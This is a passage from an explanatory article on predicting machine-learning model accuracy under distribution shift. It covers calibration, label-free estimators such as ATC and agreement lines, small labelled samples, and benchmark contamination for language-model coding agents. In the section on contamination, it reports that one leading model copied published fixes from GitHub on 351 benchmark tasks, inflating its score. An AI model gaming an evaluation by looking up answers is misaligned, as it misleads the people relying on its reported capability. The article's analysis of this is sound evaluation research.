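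The models trained on real tables had the highest OOD scores, with a median AUC of about 0.78 compared with 0.77 for those trained only on artificial tables. But their average gap was also larger, at 0.019 compared with 0.012. Choosing the models with the smaller gap would again mean choosing those that do slightly worse on the new data. Loza and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training on real tables comes from better ID performance, and that the relation between ID and OOD scores found in older tabular models still holds.

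The evidence for that relation is thin on one of the three datasets, which covers home loan repayment. The models' ID scores on it range from 0.70 to 0.74, and the ID test set has only 278 people. Even if half of them repaid, the margin of error for a single AUC would be about 0.06, so the order of the models could be largely due to chance. Two models with middling ID scores had the best OOD scores. Loza and colleagues classify this dataset as a label shift, but a pure label shift can't lower AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of positive and negative cases. If the drop is real, the borrowers within each group, those who repaid and those who didn't, must have changed as well.

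## Predicting accuracy at a new site

A team that has chosen a model still needs to know how accurate it will be at a new hospital. An accuracy gap measured elsewhere is a poor guide because accuracy varies so much between hospitals. The team can usually get plenty of images from the new hospital, but no labels, because labelling takes an expert's time. The team can still run the model on those images and look at its predictions and its confidence in each.

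### When confidence stays high

Most classifiers output a confidence with each answer, which should equal the probability that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely the two match. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every *p*, a fraction *p* of the answers it gives with confidence *p* are right. The mean confidence of such a model equals its accuracy.

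The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* cases into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of cases *n_b* in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*n*) · |accuracy in bin *b* − mean confidence in bin *b*|.

Suppose a tumour classifier labels 1,000 images at a new hospital with a mean confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 70%. People normally use ten or more bins, but two are enough to show the calculation.

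| Confidence | Images | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 700 | 97 | 79 | 18 |
| Below 90% | 300 | 77 | 49 | 28 |
| All | 1,000 | 91 | 70 | 21 |

The ECE is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 28 = 21 points. Here it equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy (91 − 70) because the model is overconfident in both bins. The ECE can never be smaller than that difference.

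A drop in accuracy does more harm when confidence stays high, because hospitals can use confidence to decide which cases a pathologist should check. In this practice, called abstention, the model leaves a case to the pathologist if its confidence is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 90%, this model decides 700 cases alone. Its confidence implies 21 mistakes, but it makes 147. A calibrated model with the same 70% accuracy would be wrong on at most a tenth of the cases it decided alone, and it would leave far more cases to the pathologist.

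Useful abstention requires more than calibration. A model that reports 70% confidence on every image and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to choose which images to check.

After training, developers can reduce a network's overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them into probabilities. If the scores for two classes differ by 3, the confidence is 95.3%. With *T* = 2, the difference becomes 1.5 and the confidence falls to 81.8%, but the answer stays the same. Developers choose *T* using labelled data from the old hospitals, so the correction may not suit a new one.

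*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under shift. Later researchers concluded from it that networks calibrated on one distribution are seldom calibrated on another, and that averaging several networks helps most. High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 500 models and found that ID accuracy, robustness to shift and calibration were largely independent.

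Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, trained a network to sort skin lesions into seven types and applied it to seven image collections from other institutions. The network's mean confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 20.8 percentage points. Temperature scaling on held-out images from the original collection reduced this error to 11.0 points. For artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the same correction reduced the error from 32.6 points to 6.5, so it worked much better for artificial damage than for images from other institutions.

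Using one temperature for all classes also hides opposite errors, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about classes that were much rarer in training. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each predicted class. On CIFAR-10 test sets containing only the two rarest classes, this reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be very useful.

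Conformal prediction is another way to express a model's uncertainty. The model gives a set of possible answers that should contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A team could then refer every case with more than one answer to a person. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the validation cases, and cases from a new hospital often aren't.

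### Difference of confidences

The simplest label-free estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence, which would be 91% in the example. Guillory and colleagues improve on this by looking at how much confidence falls between the old data and the new. They call this the difference of confidences (DoC). The steps are:

1. Measure accuracy and mean confidence on labelled validation data from the old hospitals.
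2. Measure mean confidence on unlabelled images from the new hospital.
3. Subtract the fall in confidence from the old accuracy.

If the model had 93% accuracy and 96% mean confidence at the old hospitals, and has 91% mean confidence at the new site, its predicted accuracy there is 93 − (96 − 91) = 88%. This corrects for the 3 points of overconfidence at the old hospitals but assumes that overconfidence is the same at the new site. It is 21 points there, so the prediction is 18 points too high.

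A team with labelled data from other shifts can also estimate how much accuracy tends to fall for each point that confidence falls. If accuracy fell 2.5 points per point of confidence on those shifts, the team would predict that a 5-point fall in confidence means a 12.5-point fall in accuracy, to 80.5%.

Guillory and colleagues tested both versions with 12 kinds of ImageNet network on six natural shifts. Assuming no drop in accuracy was off by 23 points on average. Mean confidence was off by 9.2 points, the simple difference by 7.2, and the version with a ratio learned from artificially corrupted images by 5.0. Measures of how easily a classifier can tell the old and new images apart were hardly better than assuming no drop.

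The method predicted accuracy poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. Accuracy there fell by 87 points on average, and the prediction was off by 39 points even with a learned ratio.

### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts low-confidence cases instead of averaging:

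1. Measure the error rate on the old hospitals' validation data, here 7%.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves 7% of the validation cases below it.
3. Count the share of the new hospital's cases below the same threshold. If it is 18%, the predicted accuracy is 82%.

The 7% of cases below the threshold need not be the 7% that the model gets wrong. Some will be right, and some errors will lie above the threshold. The method works if these two groups stay the same size, because

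predicted accuracy − actual accuracy = share above the threshold and wrong − share below it and right.

The table shows how confident errors break the balance.

| Out of 1,000 images | Old hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold, wrong | 40 | 100 |
| Below the threshold, right | 30 | 80 |
| Above the threshold, wrong | 30 | 200 |
| Above the threshold, right | 900 | 620 |
| Predicted accuracy | 93% | 82% |
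| Actual accuracy | 93% | 70% |

At the old hospitals, 30 wrong answers are above the confidence threshold and 30 right answers are below it, so they cancel out. At the new hospital, 200 wrong answers are above the threshold and only 80 right answers are below it, so the predicted accuracy is 12 points too high. The team can't detect this error from the unlabelled images, because they can see only that 820 images are above the threshold and 180 are below it.

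In tests by Garg and colleagues, ATC usually beat the alternatives. With temperature scaling and a confidence score based on all the class probabilities, its average error was 0.8 points on natural shifts from ImageNet, where DoC's was 5.8, and 2.7 points on the WILDS satellite images, where DoC's was 4.5. ATC was much less accurate when the test images showed kinds of object that were missing from the training data, such as new breeds within a broader animal class. On four such collections, its average errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, while DoC's were between 21 and 29.

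### Agreement between models

The remaining approach compares the answers of several networks, which requires no labels. In its simplest form, it estimates the accuracy of two separately trained networks as the share of new images on which they agree.

Accuracy estimates based on how often two networks agree can be badly wrong. In a two-class task, two networks that are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of images if their errors are independent. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every image, and the estimate is 100%.

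Baek and colleagues use agreement less directly. They found that when accuracy is on the line, agreement between pairs of networks is too, and that the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. The line for agreement can therefore stand in for the line for accuracy:

1. Train several networks on the old data. Checkpoints saved during one training run will also do, with somewhat larger errors.
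2. For every pair, measure agreement on the old images and on the new ones.
3. Convert these shares to the probit scale and fit a straight line through them.
4. Put the model's ID accuracy into the equation of that line and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of old images and 71% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 95% and 81%. On the probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.6. For a network with 93% ID accuracy, it predicts about 77% accuracy on the new images. A real application needs many more pairs, partly to check whether the points form a line. If they do not, the team has a warning, without needing any labels, that the estimate is unreliable.

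Baek and colleagues also developed a refined version that uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of this version and the other methods.

| Shift | Agreement line, refined | ATC | DoC | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, later years | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
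| Cell images, new laboratory batches | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Tumour patches, new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |

In the last two rows, the points did not fit a line well. For the tumour patches, the R² was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, so the check would have correctly shown the poor fit. The two lines seem to match only for neural networks. With random forests and other older methods, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

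Combining estimators can also help. Li and colleagues' tool, MOVAL, averages several class-by-class estimates. On the seven outside skin-lesion collections, its predicted accuracy was off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 8.3 for ordinary ATC and 15.3 for DoC. Li and colleagues chose which estimates to combine for each task and measure, so a team with a new task may not do as well. Across three classification tasks, the average error was 3.1 points for accuracy, but 15.8 for sensitivity (the share of true cases of a class that the model finds) and 24.1 for precision (the share of its positive answers that are right). The tool would therefore help a hospital that mainly worries about missed cancers much less than the accuracy figures suggest.

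### A test across 29 shifts

Most of these methods were first shown to work on artificially corrupted images. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' actual accuracies. A value of 1 means the method ranks the models in exactly the right order, 0 means its order is no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to rank worse models higher.

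Four methods did best overall. The published correlations average 0.68 for ATC, 0.67 for the agreement method and 0.59 for COTT, which compares the model's predicted answers with the class frequencies in the validation data. Neighborhood invariance, which checks whether slightly altering an image changes the model's answer, averages 0.51, excluding the two text datasets. DoC averages only 0.26, but the benchmark's version seems to use the fall in confidence without the ID accuracy. If so, it ranks models by their predicted gap, which is a poor way to find the most accurate one.

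The averages hide large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Neighborhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Tumour patches, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | −0.51 |
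| Birds on the "wrong" background | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | −0.19 |
| Blond men, in a test for blond hair | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.03 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | −0.79 |

The last three rows are the datasets with strong shortcuts. In the face photographs, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, and networks learn to treat male faces as evidence against blond hair. As a result, they often misclassify blond men with high confidence. Errors of this kind made the ATC estimate above too high.

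For comparison, Yu and colleagues predicted accuracy separately for each of the seven kinds of object in PACS, which are also subgroups but involve no strong shortcut. For five of the methods, the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their conclusion that shortcuts are largely to blame, although PACS differs from the other three datasets in many ways. The simpler explanation for COTT is that it assumes the classes remain about as frequent as before, but each of the three groups contains only one class.

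The results for ATC seem to conflict with a theoretical example by Garg and colleagues, in which ATC predicts accuracy exactly even though a shortcut becomes less reliable. In their example, errors and low-confidence cases occur only where the shortcut contradicts the reliable feature, so both increase at the same rate. They also show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the strongest values of the reliable feature disappear from the new data. Errors and low-confidence cases also stop increasing at the same rate if a network relies on the shortcut so heavily that it is confident even when the two features contradict each other.

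Some methods do not need good calibration. Agreement ranked models better on cell images from new laboratory batches (0.98) than on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects (0.93), even though the one model Yu and colleagues checked in each case was much worse calibrated on the cell images.

### Predicting the drop before seeing any new data

A team may want a forecast before it has any data from the new site, even unlabelled data. In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) tried to make such a forecast for detectors that warn satellite-navigation receivers of jamming, fake signals and reflected signals. The study used simulated data and 13 detectors, five of them simple physical rules and eight of them learned. Baweja created the shift by weakening the interference, which made it harder to notice. AUC fell by an average of only 0.002 when the interference was at 80% of its original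 strength, but by 0.064 at 20%.

For each detector and type of interference, Baweja calculated seven statistics without using any shifted test data, including the ID AUC, the overlap between the scores of normal and disturbed signals, and the distance between the tails of the two groups. Baweja then used these statistics in a regression to predict the average drop in AUC. When one detector was left out and its drop was predicted from the others, the R² was 0.47. Leaving out one type of interference instead gave 0.46. Detectors with a high AUC but a lot of overlap between the two groups of scores tended to lose the most AUC.

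Part of this result follows from the definition of the drop as the ID AUC minus the new AUC, since a detector that starts near chance has little room to fall. Without the ID AUC among the statistics, the R² fell to 0.34 for new detectors and 0.27 for new types of interference. The predictions were also imprecise, with a typical error of 0.028 compared with an average drop of about 0.024.

Results on field recordings were weaker. The largest set came from a 2024 test campaign in which the receiver was first stationary and then moving. On that set, R² was 0.11 for new detectors and −0.25 for new types of interference. A negative R² means that predicting the average drop every time would have been better. On two smaller sets, R² for new detectors was −0.25 and −0.13, but Baweja considers both sets too small for a firm conclusion.

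Another limit is that a prediction based only on the old data is the same for every new hospital, however different the hospitals are. A team can use it to identify a fragile detector, but not to predict where that detector will fail. Fitting the regression also requires measured drops for other detectors, so somebody must already have labelled shifted data.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

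No better method could remove any of these failures entirely. Garg and colleagues prove that labelled old data and unlabelled new data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the new site only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible relation between inputs and answers there.

A small example shows why. Suppose 90% of tumour patches and 20% of normal patches look dark, and a model labels every dark patch as a tumour. At the old hospitals, where half the patches contain tumour, its accuracy is 85%, and 55% of patches are dark. At a new hospital only 27% are dark. There are at least two explanations:

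- Under label shift, tumours have become rarer. A tumour share of 10% gives 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 20 = 27% dark patches, and the accuracy is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 80 = 81%.
- Under covariate shift, dark patches have become rarer, but each one is as likely to contain tumour as before. At the old hospitals the model was right on 81.8% of dark patches and 88.9% of pale ones, so the accuracy is 0.27 × 81.8 + 0.73 × 88.9 = 87%.

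The unlabelled images and the model's answers and confidences are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only these will predict the same accuracy for both. The true accuracy is 81% in the first case and 87% in the second, so the prediction must be wrong in at least one of them. If the hospital also uses a different rule for labelling tumours, the accuracy could differ from both figures.

Li and colleagues say that MOVAL is meant for changes of scanner, protocol or site that leave the relation between image and answer largely intact. The original and new sites should label cases in the same way and have similar patients, and each disease should preferably be about as common at both. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample. They treat strong disagreement between confidence measures as a sign that the shift may be this severe.

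### What a small labelled sample can do

You can estimate the model's accuracy at the new hospital by testing it on a random sample of labelled cases from there, without assuming anything about how the hospital differs from the old ones. If the model gets 70% of *n* independent cases right, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/*n*).

| Labelled cases | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
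|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at 70% accuracy (points) | 12.7 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

With 200 labels, the team can say that accuracy is probably between 64% and 76%. The label-free predictions in the running example (91%, 88%, 82% and 77%) are all above that range, so the team can reject them.

Each average error that Baek and colleagues report can be matched to the number of random labels that would give an equally accurate estimate. At 70% accuracy, an estimate from 200 random labels is off by about 2.6 percentage points on average. On the tumour patches, the refined agreement method was off by 5.5 points, about the same as an estimate from 45 labels, and ATC was off by 11.9 points, about the same as one from nine. On the satellite images, the agreement method was off by 1.3 points, which would take nearly 800 labels to match. A label-free estimate can therefore be as accurate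 as one from hundreds of labels or one from only a few, and a team without any labels has only indirect signs of how accurate its estimate is.

The margins in the table apply to independent cases. Suppose the 200 labels are for 20 patches from each of ten slides, and results on the same slide have a correlation of 0.1. The sample is then equivalent to 200/(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 69 independent patches, and the margin grows from 6.4 to 10.8 points. Labelling one patch from each of 200 patients is better. Rare conditions need larger or targeted samples. If 5% of patients have a tumour, a random sample of 200 patients includes about ten with a tumour, and the margin for sensitivity is close to 30 points.

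### Combining labelled and unlabelled data

The large unlabelled set can make the small labelled one more precise. A random sample may happen to contain too many easy cases, and the model's confidence can reveal this. The team scores every case 1 if its confidence is above the ATC threshold and 0 if not, then adjusts the labelled result:

accuracy ≈ accuracy on labelled cases + λ · (mean score on all cases − mean score on labelled cases).

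Suppose the model is right on 71% of 200 labelled cases. Of those 200, 85% are above the threshold, compared with 82% of all cases at the hospital, so the sample is slightly too easy. With λ = 0.31, the corrected estimate is 71 + 0.31 × (82 − 85) ≈ 70.1%.

The best λ is the covariance between score and correctness divided by the variance of the score, and the team can estimate it from the labelled cases. The value 0.31 comes from the new hospital's column in the ATC table above. Trusting the scores fully by setting λ to 1 would be worse than ignoring them, with a margin of 7.1 points instead of 6.4.

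Even the best λ reduces the margin only to 6.1 points. The reduction depends on the correlation between score and correctness, which fell from 0.54 at the old hospitals to 0.26 at the new one. If it had stayed at 0.54, the margin would be 5.3 points. Unlabelled data help least when a shift has made the model's confidence unreliable, but the correction does not depend on that confidence being right. If the confidence is useless, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the labels.

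The labeled sample has to include cases where the model is confident as well as cases where it is unsure. In the example, labeling only the unsure cases would give an accuracy of 80/180 = 44% and miss all 200 confident errors. If the team labels some kinds of case more often than others, it must weight the results to match their real proportions.

The team can also use local labels to correct the label-free method. If the model is wrong on 30% of the labelled cases, the team can move the ATC threshold until 30% of local cases fall below it, then track the share below it each month without further labels. The new threshold depends on the same kind of assumption as the old one, so the team would need to label another sample after a change of scanner or labelling rule.

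## Models trained on very broad or undisclosed data

The tumour classifier was trained on data from three named hospitals, so data from a fourth is clearly new to it. A large language model is trained on much of the public web and other material that its developer rarely lists. Outsiders can't hold out part of that data to measure in-distribution accuracy, and they often can't tell whether a public test is new to the model.

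This problem is well documented for coding agents, which are language models that read files, run programs and edit code to complete a task. The usual test for them was long SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on bugs that programmers had already fixed in public projects. The agent gets a description of the bug and the old code, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested had been trained on some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and original fix when given only the task's identification number.

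The same audit also found errors that made scores too low. Of 138 tasks that an older model had not solved consistently, 59.4% had tests or descriptions so flawed that a correct fix could fail. The public score was therefore too high on tasks that models remembered and too low on others, and nobody knows the net effect. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened such benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. This removes the clearest cases of memorisation, but it also changes which tasks the score covers.

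OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, only about 70 tasks in 100 work properly, and a model that passes 80 must have passed at least ten broken ones. It passes some of those because the tests accept incomplete fixes, and it may pass others because it already knows the original fix.

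### How answers reach a model

Keeping a test private prevents only direct leaks, one of the five kinds that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish in *Benchmark Contamination*.

| Kind | What reaches the model | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, copied or paraphrased | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The document on which somebody based the question | Ask questions that combine several sources |
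| Temporal | The outcome that the model is supposed to predict | Ask about matters still open when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Change names and numbers, or generate new questions |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolate the model and read the record of what it did |

The last kind can be large. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026) found that one leading model had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its score on the 731-task benchmark.

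Angulo and colleagues count earlier exposure to test data as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score without the ability the score is meant to measure. A company that maintains a famous open-source project may be glad that a model remembers the code, but for a company with private code, the same memory inflates the score.

### Newly written tests

One substitute for a known OOD test is to write new questions by the same method as an existing benchmark and compare the scores, as ImageNet-V2 did with photographs. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for grade-school mathematics with GSM1k, a set of new problems modeled on the public set GSM8K. Some families of models lost several points on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still rates the study as strong evidence on how to measure inflation in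 public scores.

Coding agents can now also be tested on newly written tasks, but these do not match the old ones. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote 100 change requests, almost all for public projects, and kept their solutions unpublished. The table compares scores on these tasks with scores on the repaired public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 and on DeepSWE, another newly written set.

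| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2, public (%) | DeepSWE, newly written (%) | ExpertCrowd-SWE, newly written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 71–72 | 67.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 71–72 | 63.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | – | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 71–72 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 71–72 | 32–34 |

Harder tasks, rather than memorisation, may explain some or all of Gemini 3.8 Flash's fall from 94.9% to 40.0%. Its score also differs by more than 31 points between the two newly written collections, though neither has published solutions to memorise. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose their final tasks because current models did poorly on them. They also give partial credit, and if they had counted only complete solutions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the three models below it would all have scored between 1% and 4%.

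A new test can therefore show how models perform and rank on tasks they haven't seen, but it can show how much an old score was inflated only if the new tasks are as hard as the old ones and graded the same way. The near-perfect scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 don't rule out memorisation either. Dan and colleagues cut the agents off from the internet, but they note that models may have memorised popular projects and their fixes.

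### Tasks dated after training ended

Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date of the latest material in the training data. A model can't have memorised a task that appeared later, so a drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests that older tasks had leaked into the training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses 1,055 dated programming problems from LiveCodeBench and finds this drop for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each model's own cutoff. For six later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, *InteractBench* (2026) finds only gradual change in accuracy as problems get newer.

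The absence of a drop after the training cutoff is weak evidence, though. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models did slightly better on papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average. The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. Accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On abstracts from another collection, three other models lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. Whether a drop appears depends partly on whether the question lets the model use what it remembers.

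Accuracy can also drop without any leak. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests knowledge of successive versions of software libraries. GPT-5.5's training cutoff is later than every version in the test, but the model still does worse on the newest ones, probably because programmers had written less code with them by the time it was trained.

The method also has fewer tasks to use as training cutoffs get later. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), some current models have cutoffs in mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of newer tasks. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the paper examined. Even a stated cutoff can mislead. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data end in September 2025, but its later training data run to May 2026.

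### Altered versions of known problems

If a model has learned particular problems rather than the method for solving them, changing details that don't affect the method should lower its accuracy. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, made such changes to grade-school mathematics problems. According to Angulo and colleagues, models with high scores often failed when a problem had different names, different numbers or an added irrelevant clause.

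In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the program does. The table shows the effect of all these changes together.

| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Drop | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
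| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 8.4 | 20 to 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 11.2 | 11 to 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 | 46 to 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | 14.4 | 51 to 92 |

(The last row covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop doesn't show that this model memorised more than the others.)

Renaming hurt performance the most, while rewording the bug reports had almost no effect. More than 80% of the additional actions went into finding the relevant code. In one case an agent arrived at the same fix but took 217 actions instead of 37, a difference that would not show up in the pass rate alone.

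Another possible explanation is that the altered version is harder for anyone, because the new name "LedgerSuite" tells a reader less about what the code does than the original "QuerySet". Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks published after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the alterations. This only weakly supports lost familiarity as the explanation. On the older tasks the model lost 24% of its successes, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks, a loss that chance could easily hide.

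### Harder instances

When researchers can generate problems of any difficulty, they can train a model on easy ones and test it on harder ones. They then know exactly where the boundary between ID and OOD lies, at least for this last stage of training. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) generated arithmetic word problems that take between one and 18 steps to solve. They trained small language models on problems with up to five steps, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

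| Model | 5 steps (%) | 10 steps (%) | 11–18 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 39 to 90 | 5 to 60 | 3 to 27 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 75 to 98 | 62 to 94 | 44 to 87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 66 to 80 | 33 to 53 | 20 to 28 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 98 to 98 | 83 to 88 | 69 to 75 |

Training on short problems helped with long ones, but a gap remained for every model. Part of the gap arises because longer problems have more steps where an error can occur. If each step goes wrong independently and equally often, accuracy on ten steps should be the square of accuracy on five. For the larger Llama model that gives 0.98² = 96%, close to the actual 94%. For the smaller one it gives 0.90² = 81%, but the actual figure is 60%, so something besides accumulated errors must be lowering its accuracy.

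Mordig and colleagues mainly tested whether presenting easy problems before hard ones improves the result, and found no consistent benefit. The training method mattered more. Imitating worked solutions sometimes left models less accurate on harder problems than before training. The mix of problems can matter too. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), models generalized to harder instances when the training mix included simple ones, but not when it contained only very simple ones.

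Success on longer problems of one kind is weak evidence that a model will handle other changes. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easier problems usually helped with harder ones in the same form, but helped little when the same procedure appeared in a different form.

### Image-text models and the styles they have seen

CLIP models learn from captioned web images to match pictures with descriptions. They became known for recognising objects in drawings and paintings about as readily as in photographs, which earlier image classifiers could not do. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of this ability came from drawings and paintings in the training data.

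They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They used these classifiers to extract 57 million photographs from about 200 million images. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of equal size and removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
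|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

The model trained only on photographs has a gap of 21.9 points. The model trained on the random sample has no gap, although renditions probably make up only 8% to 14% of its training images. It also has much higher effective robustness on renditions. Most of the apparent OOD accuracy was accuracy on a style the model had already seen.

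An earlier study had seemed to rule this out because CLIP still did well when trained without near-copies of the test images. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions, so the data still included images in the style of the test set.

The photographs-only model generalized a little, since 17.8% is far above chance. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But the 17.8% may be slightly too high, because the filter's precision was 98%, so about a million of the 57 million images it classified as photographs may be something else. The experiments are small by current standards, though the relative loss was about the same with 4 million images as with 57 million.

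### Robot policies

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many policies score nearly perfectly on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks whose test conditions closely resemble the training conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), released in October, changes the test conditions. It has 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, such as a moved object or camera, and 20 that occur while the robot is working, such as an obstacle that appears in its path. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests 17 policies on eight tasks. The table shows the success rates of six of the policies.

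| Policy | Usual conditions (%) | Static shifts (%) | Shifts during the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

Across all 17 policies, success fell by an average of 32.1 points under static shifts and 26.5 points under shifts during the task. The top four policies in the table differ by at most 1.4 points in the usual conditions, but by up to 17 points once conditions change. π0 has the smallest drop under static shifts, 25.1 points, and the second-lowest success rate.

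Rewording the instructions had little effect, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 94.6% of the time. This may not mean that the policies understand language well, because rewording would also have no effect on a policy that ignores its instructions. The researchers also found that models made nearly the same movements when given meaningless text instead of the instruction.

Two shifts together can lower a policy's success rate far more than either alone. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one static shift and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the same combination. With eight tasks, a policy that always succeeded at one and always failed at the rest would score 12.5%. Such different policies may have scored so similarly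 because the combination makes some of the tasks impossible.

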